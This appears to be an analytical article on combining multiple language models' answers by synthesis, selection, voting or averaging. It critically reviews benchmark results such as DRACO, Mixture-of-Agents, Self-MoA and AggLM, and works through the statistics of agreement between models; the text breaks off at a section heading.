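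The second comparison can make diversity look helpful even when using a panel lowers the score. With the weak panel, three different answers beat three copies by 2.7 points, but the aggregator did better with no panel. Kim found the same pattern with pairs of models on MultiHopRAG, a benchmark whose questions draw on several documents. Two different answers beat two copies by 9.3 points but beat a single answer by only 1.0. They scored 3.0 points lower than no panel, though that difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

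Two features of the study's design limit how far its results apply to products such as Fusion. First, the strong panel had better models, a high reasoning setting and up to 65,536 tokens per answer, while the weak panel had at most 1,024 tokens. Second, the baseline is the aggregator alone, so some of the 15.5 points may come from a middling model copying better ones. A user who could have asked the better model directly would gain less.

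Kim also tried panels made of three runs of one model, the arrangement closest to self-fusion, although a different model combined the answers. On FRAMES, the panel did not measurably change the aggregator's score (−0.8 points, with a 95% interval from −5.2 to 4.0). On MultiHopRAG, it lowered the score by 6.0 points. The type of answer may explain why these results differ from OpenRouter's 6.7-point gain. A FRAMES answer is often a name or a number, so another run can only repeat or contradict it. On DRACO, a second run has many chances to add something the first run missed, because an answer can earn credit on about 39 separate criteria.

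### Different models

Replacing the second Opus run with GPT-5.5 raised the score by 2.1 points in OpenRouter's June test. GPT-5.5 alone scored 1.2 points higher than Opus alone, so not all of the gain came from using different models.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a difference of similar size on questions with checkable answers. A mixed panel of three answers from a group of six models with similar accuracy scored 2.7 points higher on average than three separate runs of the best single model. The advantage ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points across 60 ways of dividing the questions into one set for choosing the models and another for testing them. On a mathematics benchmark, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

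Both sides had the same number of answers, so extra attempts cannot explain the gap. Chen attributes it to correlated errors. Failures had a correlation of 0.80 across repeated runs of one model and 0.42 across different models, where 0 means that failures are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. If a model misunderstands a question, it will probably misunderstand it again on the next run, while another model has a better chance of reading it correctly.

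*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) has a similar result for formal logic. A mix of models beat the same number of agents all running the best single model, even when those agents used varied prompts. Adding copies of one model often stopped helping beyond a moderate number.

A different model is less useful when it is much weaker than the rest. In May, OpenRouter added Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 43.5 alone, to the panel of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the total went from 66.0 to 65.9. Scores rose by 2.4 points in the academic domain, 1.6 in product comparison and 0.9 in medicine. They fell by 2.7 in general knowledge, 1.6 on questions about hard-to-find facts, 1.3 each in technology and personalized assistance, and 1.1 in law. Thomas reads this as a sign that one model can hold back the others.

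The domains are too small to show that. DRACO has nine general-knowledge questions, so one answer that lost 24 points would account for the whole drop. In June, adding the same Gemini model to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 raised the total by 0.7 points, which is also within the range of chance. Together, the two tests suggest that adding a third, much weaker member made almost no difference on average, though it required another full research run.

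TrustedRouter credits its top score to a wider panel, and in particular to two open-weight models, Kimi and DeepSeek. It argues that open-weight models disagree with the rest of the panel in different ways than two closed models disagree with each other. Its results don't test this, because it compares its panel with smaller ones that OpenRouter ran on a different setup. Even alone, GPT-5.5 and Opus both scored higher on TrustedRouter's setup than on OpenRouter's. A fair test would run the two-model and five-model panels on the same setup.

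### The choice of synthesizer

In one controlled comparison, TrustedRouter kept the five panel reports and the judge's analysis the same and changed only the model that wrote the final answer. The score was 70.6 with Opus 4.8 and 62.2 with GPT-5.5. This 8.4-point gap is larger than any gain OpenRouter got in June by changing the members of a panel.

GPT-5.5 scored 63.0 alone. As the synthesizer, it had its own report, four others and a comparison of all five, but the result scored no better. An operator who had tested only this setup would have concluded that panels don't work.

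A model's score when it answers alone is a poor guide to how well it will synthesize other models' answers. GPT-5.5 was 2.3 points ahead of Opus as a single model but far behind as a synthesizer. Grok 4.6 scored 50.19 alone in the Standard Council study and 69.12 when it wrote from three other models' answers. In May, Gemini 3 Flash scored 42.0 alone and 63.8 as the budget panel's synthesizer, although the doubts about the May scores apply to these figures too.

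The software company Merge reached the opposite conclusion from TrustedRouter. In *Outperform frontier models with Merge Fusion*, Gogri reports that Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, matched the quality of a frontier synthesizer, and advises customers to spend on the panel and save on the synthesizer. Merge used only 25 DRACO questions, so its margin of error is probably about twice that of a 100-question test, and Gogri gives no full table of scores. Merge also reports that its best panel beat Fable 5 by 8.5 points, but Fable refused one of the 25 questions in both runs. If that refusal was scored as zero, it would account for two or three of those points.

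The two findings may both be right. How well a model synthesizes could depend on particular tendencies, such as how much of the source material it keeps, that a small model may have and a larger one may lack. Operators therefore have to try several models as the synthesizer, which takes fairly little extra work because they can reuse the same panel answers.

### The separate report

None of OpenRouter's published tests removes only the judge's report, so its scores can't show whether the report helps. The closest test is Wu and colleagues' comparison of Standard Council with direct fusion, which used the same panel answers and the same writing model, Grok 4.6. They also graded Grok and the panel members, each on its own.

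| | Score | Words in the final answer | Tokens written, including the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Council | 70.98 | 4,746 | 70,413 |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 70.52 | 5,333 | 24,035 |
| Direct fusion | 69.12 | 4,101 | 52,584 |
| Grok 4.6 alone | 50.19 | 2,277 | 8,266 |

The other two panel members, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 64.81 and 62.65.

Standard Council beat direct fusion by an average of 1.87 points. To see how much this depended on the particular questions, Wu and colleagues recalculated the average difference 10,000 times, each time drawing 100 questions at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. In 95% of the draws the difference was between 0.33 and 3.48 points, so a different mix of similar questions would probably still have favoured Standard Council. But each system answered each question only once, so this range doesn't account for how much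 the scores might change if the systems answered the same questions again.

Standard Council won on only 49 questions, lost on 46 and tied on five. Its higher average comes from larger margins on some of the questions it won.

The model versions give another reason to doubt the result. Grok's provider returns a version label with each answer. All of Standard Council's answers were labeled `grok-4.6-build`. Direct fusion ran three days later, and its answers had that label on 68 questions and plain `grok-4.6` on the other 32. On the 68 questions with matching labels, the result reversed, with direct fusion scoring 1.69 points higher (interval 0.62 to 2.80) and winning 43 questions to 20.

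By subtraction, Standard Council must have led by about 9.4 points on the remaining 32 questions, winning 29 and losing three. Its entire lead therefore comes from questions on which the two methods may have used different versions of Grok. The labels don't prove that they did, because the provider doesn't say whether different labels mean different underlying models. Wu and colleagues also split the questions after the fact, and the 32 may differ from the 68 in some other way. But the contrast between 29 to 3 on the 32 questions and 20 to 43 on the 68 is unlikely to be chance, so the 1.87 points can't count as evidence for the report.

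The reversal also doesn't show that the report does harm, because the methods differed in other ways even on the 68 questions. Standard Council made an extra call and wrote about three times as many tokens after the panel finished, which should have helped it, but its writer never saw the panel's answers, which may have hurt it. To separate these effects, an experiment would need to use one fixed version of Grok and equal token limits, and compare results when the synthesizer gets the report, the raw answers or both. Wu and colleagues did not test giving it both, which is what OpenRouter does.

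Wu and colleagues had a second grader, a GLM model, score 30 of the questions, chosen in advance. It put Standard Council 2.84 points ahead of direct fusion, and the main grader put it 2.49 points ahead on the same questions. Both intervals included zero, so neither result rules out that the two methods do equally well. The graders also disagreed about which method did better on eight of the 30 questions. A second grader also can't correct for a change in the model that wrote the answers.

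Kim has some indirect evidence on what a system can lose by passing on only condensed material. In one experiment, a single model read documents and produced several answers, and the aggregator then worked from the documents, the answers or both. On FRAMES, the aggregator was right 65.6% of the time with the documents, 47.2% with the answers alone and 65.7% with both, which favours letting the last model see the originals. On MultiHopRAG, the figures were 91.0%, 74.7% and 80.7%, so the aggregator did best with the documents alone. The comparison with Standard Council is loose because short answers contain much less than its 7,150-word reports.

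### Beating the best member

In the Standard Council results, the pipeline beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 87 of 100 questions and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 86. Against Claude Opus 5, it won 49, lost 49 and tied two. Its average score was 0.47 points higher than Claude's (interval from −0.69 to 1.61), and neither scored clearly higher in any of the ten domains.

The panel added almost nothing for someone who already knew that Claude was the strongest of the three models on these questions. Someone who picked one of the three at random would have averaged about 66 points, five fewer than with the panel. Choosing the best of the three answers to each question after seeing the grades would have scored 72.35. No real system can do that, but it shows that Wu and colleagues' synthesizer scored 1.36 points less than the best answers it was given.

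OpenRouter's June panels did better by this measure, beating their best members by 3.7 to 8.3 points. One possible reason is web search, which let OpenRouter's panel members each find different sources, while Standard Council's could only recall what they already knew. On the six questions that ask for a hard-to-find fact, Standard Council scored 44.20, below both GPT (46.53) and Gemini (47.07). If no panel member knows the fact, a synthesizer without search can't find it in their answers or look it up.

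Another reason may be the gap between panel members. In OpenRouter's June test, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same, whereas Claude Opus 5 led the next model in Standard Council by nearly six points. The two weaker models had less to add to Claude's answer, and whenever the analyst chose their version of a point over Claude's, it risked choosing a worse one.

### More computation and longer answers

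A fair test of a panel would let the single model use as much computation as the panel does. None of the tests on DRACO did this. In Standard Council, Claude alone matched the pipeline with about a third of the tokens. Chen came closest to a fair test by equalizing the number of answers, but only for questions with short, checkable answers. On those questions, mixing models scored two or three points higher.

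Answer length may also affect the scores. In the table of Standard Council results, Grok on its own wrote by far the shortest answers and scored almost 19 points below the next system. The other three wrote between 4,100 and 5,300 words and scored within two points of each other. Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, and a synthesizer given three long texts will tend to write at length. Some of Grok's improvement from 50 to about 70 may come simply from writing twice as much. The interval for Standard Council's lead over Grok is also wide, from 15 to 29 points, which suggests that a few very poor answers pulled Grok's average down.

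Thomas argues that DRACO's negative criteria make it hard to score higher by being verbose, because a model that says more also makes more mistakes. But in practice the penalties are small. Standard Council earned 73.00 points for meeting positive criteria and lost 2.01 for faults, including 1.76 for presentation. An answer could therefore pad its coverage considerably before the penalties cancelled the benefit. Wu and colleagues say it would take a separate experiment to find out whether their graders prefer longer answers.

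Microsoft's results show that extra work can improve answers without a panel. Critique, in which a second model reviews and improves one model's draft, scored 7.0 points higher on DRACO than the best system in the benchmark's original paper. That system was another company's product, so a comparison with Microsoft's own Researcher running on one model is more useful. Against that baseline, Critique improved breadth and depth by 3.33 points, presentation by 3.04 and factual accuracy by 2.58, according to gauravanand. Microsoft ran every question five times, more than in any of the panel tests, and the improvements were statistically significant in eight of the ten domains. Microsoft has not published a score for Council, its mode with a panel and a judge, or compared Critique with a panel at the same cost.

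### Results outside DRACO

LiteLLM took its 21 terminal tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 benchmark. The panel of Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 completed 14 of them, while Fable 5 alone completed 9. Fable 5 reads the panel's work and writes the next step itself, without a separate report, so this is direct fusion repeated on almost every turn.

Both versions solved the same eight tasks. The panel also solved six that Fable alone missed, including cracking a password hash and writing a compression program, but it timed out on one that Fable alone solved. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would turn up about one time in eight. LiteLLM calls the result "directional" because it ran each version only once. Fable alone ran out of time on two of the six tasks that only the panel solved, so a longer limit might have narrowed the gap.

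The panel's cost mattered less here than on a single question. It needed 169 turns, compared with 395 for Fable alone, because better steps meant fewer corrections. Total spending rose from $67 to $92, but the cost per completed task fell from $7.46 to $6.55. The median turn took 30 seconds, up from six. LiteLLM did not try spending the additional $25 on more attempts by Fable, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the other two models and how much from the bigger budget.

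The strongest evidence against synthesis comes from *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026). A team of different models answered 42 tasks in seven categories, and another model blended their answers to each task into one, without a separate report. A group of graders compared the blended answer with one from Claude Opus alone and did not prefer the blended answer on any task. Its estimated win rate was 18%, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. When graders with no part in the pipeline repeated the comparisons, the differences across the experiment shrank by 53 to 67%, but their direction stayed the same.

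This is hard to reconcile with DRACO, where direct fusion of three answers came within two points of the best panel member and beat the other two. The grading method may partly explain the difference. DRACO's grader ticks off points one at a time, so an answer gains from every additional fact it includes. A grader that compares two whole answers can also mark down a blend for being repetitive or badly organized. Maryanskyy and colleagues blame the blending itself, because mixing an outstanding answer with weaker ones loses the advantage that simply picking it would keep.

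## Voting, averaging, picking one answer and writing a new one

Maryanskyy and colleagues argue that blending answers loses the advantage of the best one. If so, instead of writing a new answer, a system might do better to take a vote, average the answers, or pick one and pass it on unchanged. Each of these methods has its own requirements, and long research reports rarely meet those for voting or averaging.

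### What each method needs

A vote returns the answer that the most panel members gave. It assumes that the most consistent answer is more likely to be correct (*CoT-based Synthesizer*, 2025), but this assumption fails when the models make the same mistake. Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same.

*BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) describes three voting rules that a University of Aveiro team used in BioASQ, a competition in biomedical question answering. For yes-or-no questions, the majority wins and a tie counts as yes. For questions that ask for a name, each model ranks up to five candidates, and a candidate earns 1/(60 + rank) from every list that includes it. A candidate's score therefore depends mostly on how many models list it. A name that two models rank fifth gets 2/65, or 0.031, and beats a name that only one model lists, even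 in first place, which gets 1/61, or 0.016. For questions that ask for a list, an item stays if most of the models named it.

None of these rules can combine paragraphs, because two paragraphs almost never match. After the first of the competition's four rounds, the team replaced voting with a model that either chose the best answer or wrote a combined one. The team did this partly because a vote doesn't check whether the retrieved documents support an answer.

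An average needs numbers that measure the same thing.

Selection works with any kind of answer, but it needs a good chooser. The chooser can be a language model that compares the answers or a reward model, which is trained to score each answer. The chosen answer stays coherent because nobody edits it. It also keeps its mistakes, and the user loses anything useful in the other answers.

In synthesis, the writer has to merge the answers while keeping conditions attached to the numbers they belong to, dropping wrong claims and choosing between conflicting ones. Some systems give the writer more than the answers; one version of the *Thomson* prompt also includes each candidate's reasoning, labeled separately from the answer.

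Synthesis can produce a correct answer that no candidate contained. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) reports that this happened on about 1% of questions, for instance when several attempts at a problem contained different arithmetic errors and the synthesizer could correct each one using the others. The synthesized answer differed from the majority's more often, on 5 to 7% of questions, and was right in 82 to 86% of those cases.

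### When an average makes no sense

Suppose two models give the population of a town. One gives 40,000, which covers the people living inside the town's boundary, and the other gives 100,000, which includes the suburbs. Both figures are right for the area they cover, but their mean, 70,000, is wrong for either area.

A vote would end in a tie. Picking one answer would give a correct figure, though perhaps for the wrong area. A synthesizer can give both figures and explain the difference, as long as the panel's answers include what was counted. But it can also merge the figures, as averaging does, by writing "between 40,000 and 100,000", which presents two known quantities as one uncertain quantity.

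Estimates for different years, currencies or groups of people cause the same problem. For the question about New Zealand's structural-steel market, Standard Council's analyst flagged inconsistent project quantities in the panel's answers. According to Wu and colleagues, its instruction to the writer was "Do not combine into a false average without stating methods."

### Averaging forecasts

Forecasts are well suited to averaging because every model estimates the probability of the same event. Researchers often score them with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

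Suppose two models give an event a 60% and a 90% chance, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The mean forecast, 75%, scores 0.0625, which is better. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) explains that squared error is a convex function, one that curves upward, so the mean forecast can never score worse than the average of the separate scores. The improvement equals the variance of the forecasts, here 0.0225, so averaging helps more when the models disagree more. The best single forecast can still score much better than the mean, as the 90% forecast does here.

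One bad run can still change the mean a lot. If four runs return 95% and a fifth fails and returns 50%, the mean is 86%. Averaging the log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*), gives 91%, but the guarantee no longer applies. The median stays at 95%.

The investment firm Bridgewater compared several ways of combining ten forecasts from repeated runs of its system. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) report the results in *AIA Forecaster*:

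| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.1182 or 0.1199 |
| A model picks one of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and writes a new forecast | 0.1168 |
| Mean | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Mean, unless a model with search is confident of a better forecast | 0.1125 |
| Mean, moved away from 50% by a fixed formula | 0.1076 |

The model that picked one of the ten forecasts scored between the paper's two figures for a single forecast, so it was apparently no better than a random choice. The model that wrote a new forecast did better, but still did worse than simple arithmetic. Alur and colleagues read that model's reasoning and found that it gave too much weight to outliers.

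In the system that beat the mean, a supervisor model looks for disagreements among the ten forecasts, runs searches to settle them, and then proposes a new forecast with a confidence level. The system uses the proposal only if confidence is high and otherwise keeps the mean. The improvement over the mean was only 0.0015, and the test doesn't show how much of that came from the searches and how much from discarding proposals made with lower confidence.

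The fixed formula, which didn't require a model to read anything, helped about four times as much. Language models tend to hedge, so Alur and colleagues multiplied the log odds of the mean forecast by √3, which turns 60% into 67%.

Removing weak forecasts before averaging seems to help little. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) started with thirty forecasts per question from forecasting tournaments and kept the ten or twenty with the best-rated explanations. The rating was the best predictor of a single forecast's accuracy, but filtering by it barely improved the combined forecast, especially when the forecasts were combined by taking the median, which already ignores most extreme forecasts. Taking the median also helps when all the forecasts come from one model. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), the median of five runs was generally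 better than a single run.

Another option is to average the answers using weights learned from past forecasts. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) divided 70 forecasters into 16 overlapping comparison groups and looked for pairs of weaker models whose weighted average could match the strongest model in the group. They found such a pair in 11 groups, and came within 5% of the strongest model's Brier score in all 16. Each group had about 70 possible pairs, and finding one good pair among them is easier than naming it in advance. Adding more models did not reliably help.

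### Discussion before averaging

Models can also read each other's forecasts before the system combines them, though the panel's answers are then no longer independent. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) had groups of three models forecast 202 questions, read each other's forecasts and reasoning, and forecast again. They scored each group's median forecast by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. With three different models that had the same background information, log loss improved by about 4%, from 0.501 to 0.481. With three copies of one model, log loss rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

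Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) found a similar pattern in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*. Three small models from different companies exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. In one task, they estimated the number of disks in a jar from a photograph. The average of a group's first estimates was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.8, and the number the group agreed on by a factor of about 2.5. Seeing the other models' numbers without discussion also helped, but less. The agreed answers also beat averages when the models rated conference papers or forecast World Cup results. Discussion did not improve the answers of groups made up of copies of one model.

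These results don't contradict Bridgewater's. Bridgewater's forecasts came from repeated runs of one system, and in both discussion studies the groups that didn't benefit were copies of one model.

### The argument for picking one answer

Long reports can't be averaged, so the practical choice is usually between picking one (selection) and writing a new one from them (synthesis). Maryanskyy and colleagues argue that selection makes use of a panel's diversity, while synthesis wastes it.

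Their argument needs three quantities. *M* is the average quality of the panel's answers, which is what a random pick would achieve. *O* is the average quality of the best answer to each question, which is what a perfect chooser would achieve. The third, *s*, measures how good the actual chooser is. If the answers it picks have average quality *Q*, then

*s* = (*Q* − *M*) / (*O* − *M*)

A random chooser has an *s* of 0 and a perfect one has an *s* of 1. Rearranging gives *Q* = *M* + *s*(*O* − *M*). This equation follows from the definition of *s*, although Maryanskyy and colleagues present it as an assumption. They do have to assume that a chooser's *s* stays about the same when the panel changes.

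The next premise is that a diverse panel has a lower average than the best single model, but a higher ceiling. Call the best model's average quality *B*. *M* is below *B* because the panel includes weaker models, and *O* is above *B* because those models sometimes give the best answer. The panel with its chooser is exactly as good as the best model alone when *M* + *s*(*O* − *M*) = *B*. Solving for *s* gives the threshold:

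*s*\* = (*B* − *M*) / (*O* − *M*)

The panel beats the best model only when the chooser is above *s*\*; below that, the user would do better to ask the best model alone.

Maryanskyy and colleagues also assume that choosing among answers from copies of one model doesn't help, because the answers are about equally good. In their experiment, independent graders called all 756 comparisons involving such copies a tie. But one of the three graders called almost everything a tie. The assumption is also false on hard mathematics. In *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025), a small model solved 36% of the problems in a competition on a single attempt, while at least one of eight attempts was right on 61%.

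The last premise, that synthesis does no choosing at all, is the most open to doubt. If the writer blends everything, its *s* is about 0 and the result is only as good as the panel's average, or worse if the blend is incoherent. But a good writer can choose between individual claims, taking a cost from one answer and a date from another, and the result can then be better than any single answer from the panel.

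### What the experiment found

The 42 tasks in Maryanskyy and colleagues' experiment included coding, ethics, science and summarization. The main panel was Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. As before, the win rates are against a single answer from Claude Opus, and 0.5 is an even result.

| Panel | Method | Win rate, original graders | Win rate, independent graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Selection | 0.810 | 0.611 |
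| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Voting | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini | Synthesis | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Opus three times | Selection | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, Gemini, Claude Haiku | Selection | 0.929 | 0.726 |

For selection, three other models compared the answers in pairs and picked a winner. The same three models then graded that winner against the Opus answer, so a high score partly reflects agreement with their own earlier choice. With independent graders, selection's lead over an even result fell from 0.310 to 0.111. Selection still beat synthesis, but the gap shrank from 0.631 to 0.299. The independent graders' results come from only two models, because Maryanskyy and colleagues excluded one that called almost everything a tie.

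The original graders also differed widely. Claude Sonnet gave selection from the main panel a win rate of 0.958, while DeepSeek gave it 0.595.

The voting result doesn't apply to votes on short answers, because the three panel models voted for the best of their three reports. If each had voted for its own, the vote would have been tied and the system would have picked a report at random.

The synthesis result is also limited to one setup, in which Claude Sonnet wrote every blended answer in one step, from one prompt and without a separate report. TrustedRouter's test showed that the choice of synthesizer can matter a lot, so a result from one synthesizer can't settle whether synthesis works. Sonnet was also one of the original graders, though that would be more likely to raise the synthesis score than to lower it.

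The panel with Haiku, a cheaper and weaker model, had the highest win rate. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak answer makes the best one easier to recognize. But Haiku replaced GPT-5.4, so removing GPT-5.4 could also explain the gain. The researchers had not planned this comparison and treat it as exploratory.

### The threshold applied to Standard Council

Wu and colleagues didn't calculate *s*, but they published the scores it requires. The three panel members scored 64.81, 62.65 and 70.52 on DRACO, so *M* is 65.99 and *B*, Claude's score, is 70.52. Taking the best of the three answers to each question gives an *O* of 72.35. The threshold is therefore

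*s*\* = (70.52 − 65.99) / (72.35 − 65.99) ≈ 0.71

A chooser would have to close 71% of the gap between random and perfect picking to match a user who always asks Claude. The figure is this high because Claude scored well above the other two and less than two points below a perfect chooser.

The same formula can be applied to a synthesizer's score, although a synthesizer doesn't pick an answer and its *s* can go above 1. Standard Council's score of 70.98 corresponds to an *s* of about 0.78, and direct fusion's 69.12 to about 0.49. If synthesis only returned the panel's average, both methods would score about 66, with an *s* near 0. So the blending premise doesn't hold here, even for direct fusion, the method closest to the one Maryanskyy and colleagues tested.

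The earlier doubts about these scores still apply, so the calculation can't show that Standard Council is better than direct fusion or that it really exceeds the threshold. *O* is also probably slightly too high, because picking the highest of three grades favours answers that the grader happened to overrate. A lower *O* would raise the threshold.

On 42 of the 100 questions, Standard Council scored higher than all three answers it worked from. Some of those wins may be grading noise, but a method that only picks one of the three answers can't score higher than the best of them. On 57 questions, Standard Council scored lower than the best of the three, which is the loss Maryanskyy and colleagues warn about.

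### Mixture-of-Agents and Self-MoA

The selection argument was meant to settle a dispute over whether a panel should mix models. The dispute began with *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the layered design. Several models answer, the models in the next layer read those answers and write improved ones, and a single model writes the final answer. The prompt for the writing models includes a warning that some of the information they receive may be biased or incorrect.

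Wang and colleagues tested the design on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4 grader compares each answer with one from an earlier GPT-4 model. With six open models and three layers, the system had a length-corrected win rate of 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. They also concluded that using different models helps, because in a smaller, two-layer version, six different models scored 61.3% and six answers from one model scored 56.7%.

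Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*. They used the same six models and the same writer. The mixed panel scored 59.1%, while combining six answers from WizardLM, the strongest of those models, scored 65.7%. They called this second method Self-MoA. WizardLM alone scored 53.1%, so combining its repeated answers added more than twelve points. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that combining answers from copies of one model adds nothing.

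Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that the combining step explains the difference. On their account, Li and colleagues' synthesis fell below the threshold, while repeated rounds of refinement lifted Mixture-of-Agents above it. But the mixed panel also won in Wang and colleagues' two-layer version, which has no repeated rounds.

A simpler explanation is that the two papers repeated different models. Li and colleagues suspected this because the 2024 paper doesn't name the model it repeated. Another table in that paper scores each model as a source of answers for the writer. Qwen1.5-110B gets 56.7%, the same as the unnamed model, so it may be the unnamed model. WizardLM gets 63.8% in that table, higher than the mixed panel's 61.3%. If the table does use repeated answers from each model, the 2024 results already contained the Self-MoA finding.

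Li and colleagues then measured how much quality and diversity each matter. They built more than 70 panels from three small models, one each for general knowledge, code and mathematics, and fitted the equation

*t* = *αq* + *βd* + *γ*

where *t* is the combined system's score, *q* is the average accuracy of the panel, *d* is the diversity of its answers and *γ* is a constant. They put *q* and *d* on the same scale, so that *α* and *β* are comparable. Both helped on all three benchmarks, but quality mattered more. On the code benchmark *α* was 4.5 and *β* was 1.4, and on the general-knowledge benchmark they were closer, at 2.6 and 1.8.

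Mixing therefore helps mainly when the models are about equally good. When questions from the three fields came in random order, a panel of the code and mathematics models scored 60.04%, slightly higher than the 59.69% from six answers by the code model alone. Sending each question to the specialist for its field scored 62.73%, but this requires knowing the field in advance. In another test, which started with a panel of thirty answers from one model, adding a second model of similar strength raised accuracy by about two points, while adding a weaker one lowered it by more than one and a half points.

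The 2024 paper also compared synthesis with selection, although Maryanskyy and colleagues write that neither paper varied the combining method. Wang and colleagues had one model either write a combined answer or pick one of the six, and the combined answers were clearly better. The models were much older than those in the later experiment, and the instructions were mostly simpler. If the model was bad at choosing, that would explain the result, since a model that can't recognize the best answer has a low *s* whatever the panel contains.

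### Training a model to combine answers

In all the tests described so far, ordinary models combined the answers by following a prompt. Zhao and colleagues instead trained a small open model with 1.7 billion parameters to combine them. Their system, AggLM, reads eight attempts at a mathematics problem and writes a final solution. During training, it receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

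When most attempts at a training problem agree on the right answer, a model can earn the reward by copying the majority. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept every set of attempts in which the most common answer was wrong and added half as many sets in which it was right. This mix worked better than training only on the sets in which the most common answer was wrong, or on all the available sets.

The table shows results on AIME 2025, a competition for high-school students. The last column gives *s* for these scores, with one attempt as *M* and a perfect choice from the eight attempts as *O*.

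| Method | Problems solved | *s* |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 35.7% | 0 |
| A large reward model picks one of eight | 40.4% | 0.18 |
| The untrained model writes a solution from all eight | 44.9% | 0.36 |
| Majority vote | 45.9% | 0.40 |
| AggLM | 50.0% | 0.56 |
| At least one of the eight is right | 61.4% | 1 |

Selection did worst here, whereas it did best in Maryanskyy and colleagues' experiment. Voting suits mathematics because the answers are easy to match, and the reward model was poor at identifying the right solution. AggLM improved on the vote most when few of the attempts agreed. When most attempts gave the same answer, it was usually correct, and the two methods did equally well.

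AggLM also worked on solutions from a stronger model that it had not seen in training, beating the vote by one point on AIME 2025 and by more than eight on another competition. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the size of these gains is uncertain even though Zhao and colleagues sampled many attempts at each problem.

This kind of training needs answers that a program can check, and a research report doesn't have them. *Compute as Teacher* uses synthesized answers as a training signal when no reference answer exists. On HealthBench, a benchmark of open-ended health questions, its synthesis scored significantly higher than the next best method.

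## Agreement: when the same answer from several models is evidence

A judge that lists the panel's agreements and a synthesizer that states them as fact both rely on the same assumption as a vote. An agreement's value as evidence depends on how the models reached it.

### What the models agree on

Answers agree on a claim only if they make it about the same thing, for the same period and under the same definition. An answer that leaves the claim out is no evidence for or against it. If two of three models give the same date and the third gives none, only two answers support that date.

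Suppose three models all answer that a town's library opened in 1904. One found the date in the council's minutes, another in a newspaper report of the ceremony and the third on the back of a photograph. They reached the same answer for different reasons, so the date is wrong only if three separate records contain the same mistake. If all three instead took the year from the foundation stone, they also share a reason, and it is a poor one, because builders lay a foundation stone before a building opens. If all three read the same local history website, one typing error on the site could give them all the wrong date.

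The vote is three for 1904 in every case. Shared sources can also be hard to spot. Two websites may have copied the date from the same encyclopedia, and models that answer from memory may have learned it from the same training text.

### The argument from agreement

A claim that several models share is probably true if the models answered independently, each is right more often than wrong, and their mistakes seldom coincide.

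A calculation for two models shows how much each premise matters. Let *p* be the accuracy of each model and *r* the correlation between their errors. Both models are right with probability *p*² + *r*·*p*(1−*p*), and both are wrong with probability (1−*p*)² + *r*·*p*(1−*p*). Correlation adds the same amount to each, because it leaves fewer questions on which one model is right and the other wrong. Two right answers always match if the question has a single correct answer. Two wrong answers match only some of the time, with probability *c*. The chance that an agreed answer is right is therefore

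P(right given agreement) = (*p*² + *r*·*p*(1−*p*)) / (*p*² + *r*·*p*(1−*p*) + *c*·((1−*p*)² + *r*·*p*(1−*p*)))

| Accuracy *p* | Correlation *r* | Chance *c* that wrong answers match | How often the models agree | How often an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 1/3 | 52% | 94% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 66% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 71% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1/3 | 28% | 57% |
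| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 89% | 96% |

In the first row, the two models' errors are unrelated, so when both are wrong on a four-option question, they pick the same wrong option only a third of the time. The third row is more realistic. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models were both wrong on such a question, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time. The models agree more often in the third row than in the first, but the share of all questions on which they agree and are wrong rises from 3% to 12%.

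Whether each model is usually right matters less when wrong answers can differ. Two independent models that are each right only 40% of the time are still right 57% of the time when they agree, as the fifth row shows. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so *c* is 1, and the same two models would be right only 31% of the time when they agree. The relevant accuracy is a model's accuracy on similar questions, because a model that is right 90% of the time overall may do much worse on obscure dates.

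Keeping the answers apart isn't enough to make them independent. OpenRouter's Fusion gives every panel model web search, so several may open the same page. For a claim they all copy from it, *r* and *c* are both close to 1. The formula then returns *p*, as in the fourth row, and *p* is roughly the reliability of the page. The agreement is still good evidence that the page contains the claim, since three models are unlikely to misread it in the same way.

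### How often models make the same mistakes

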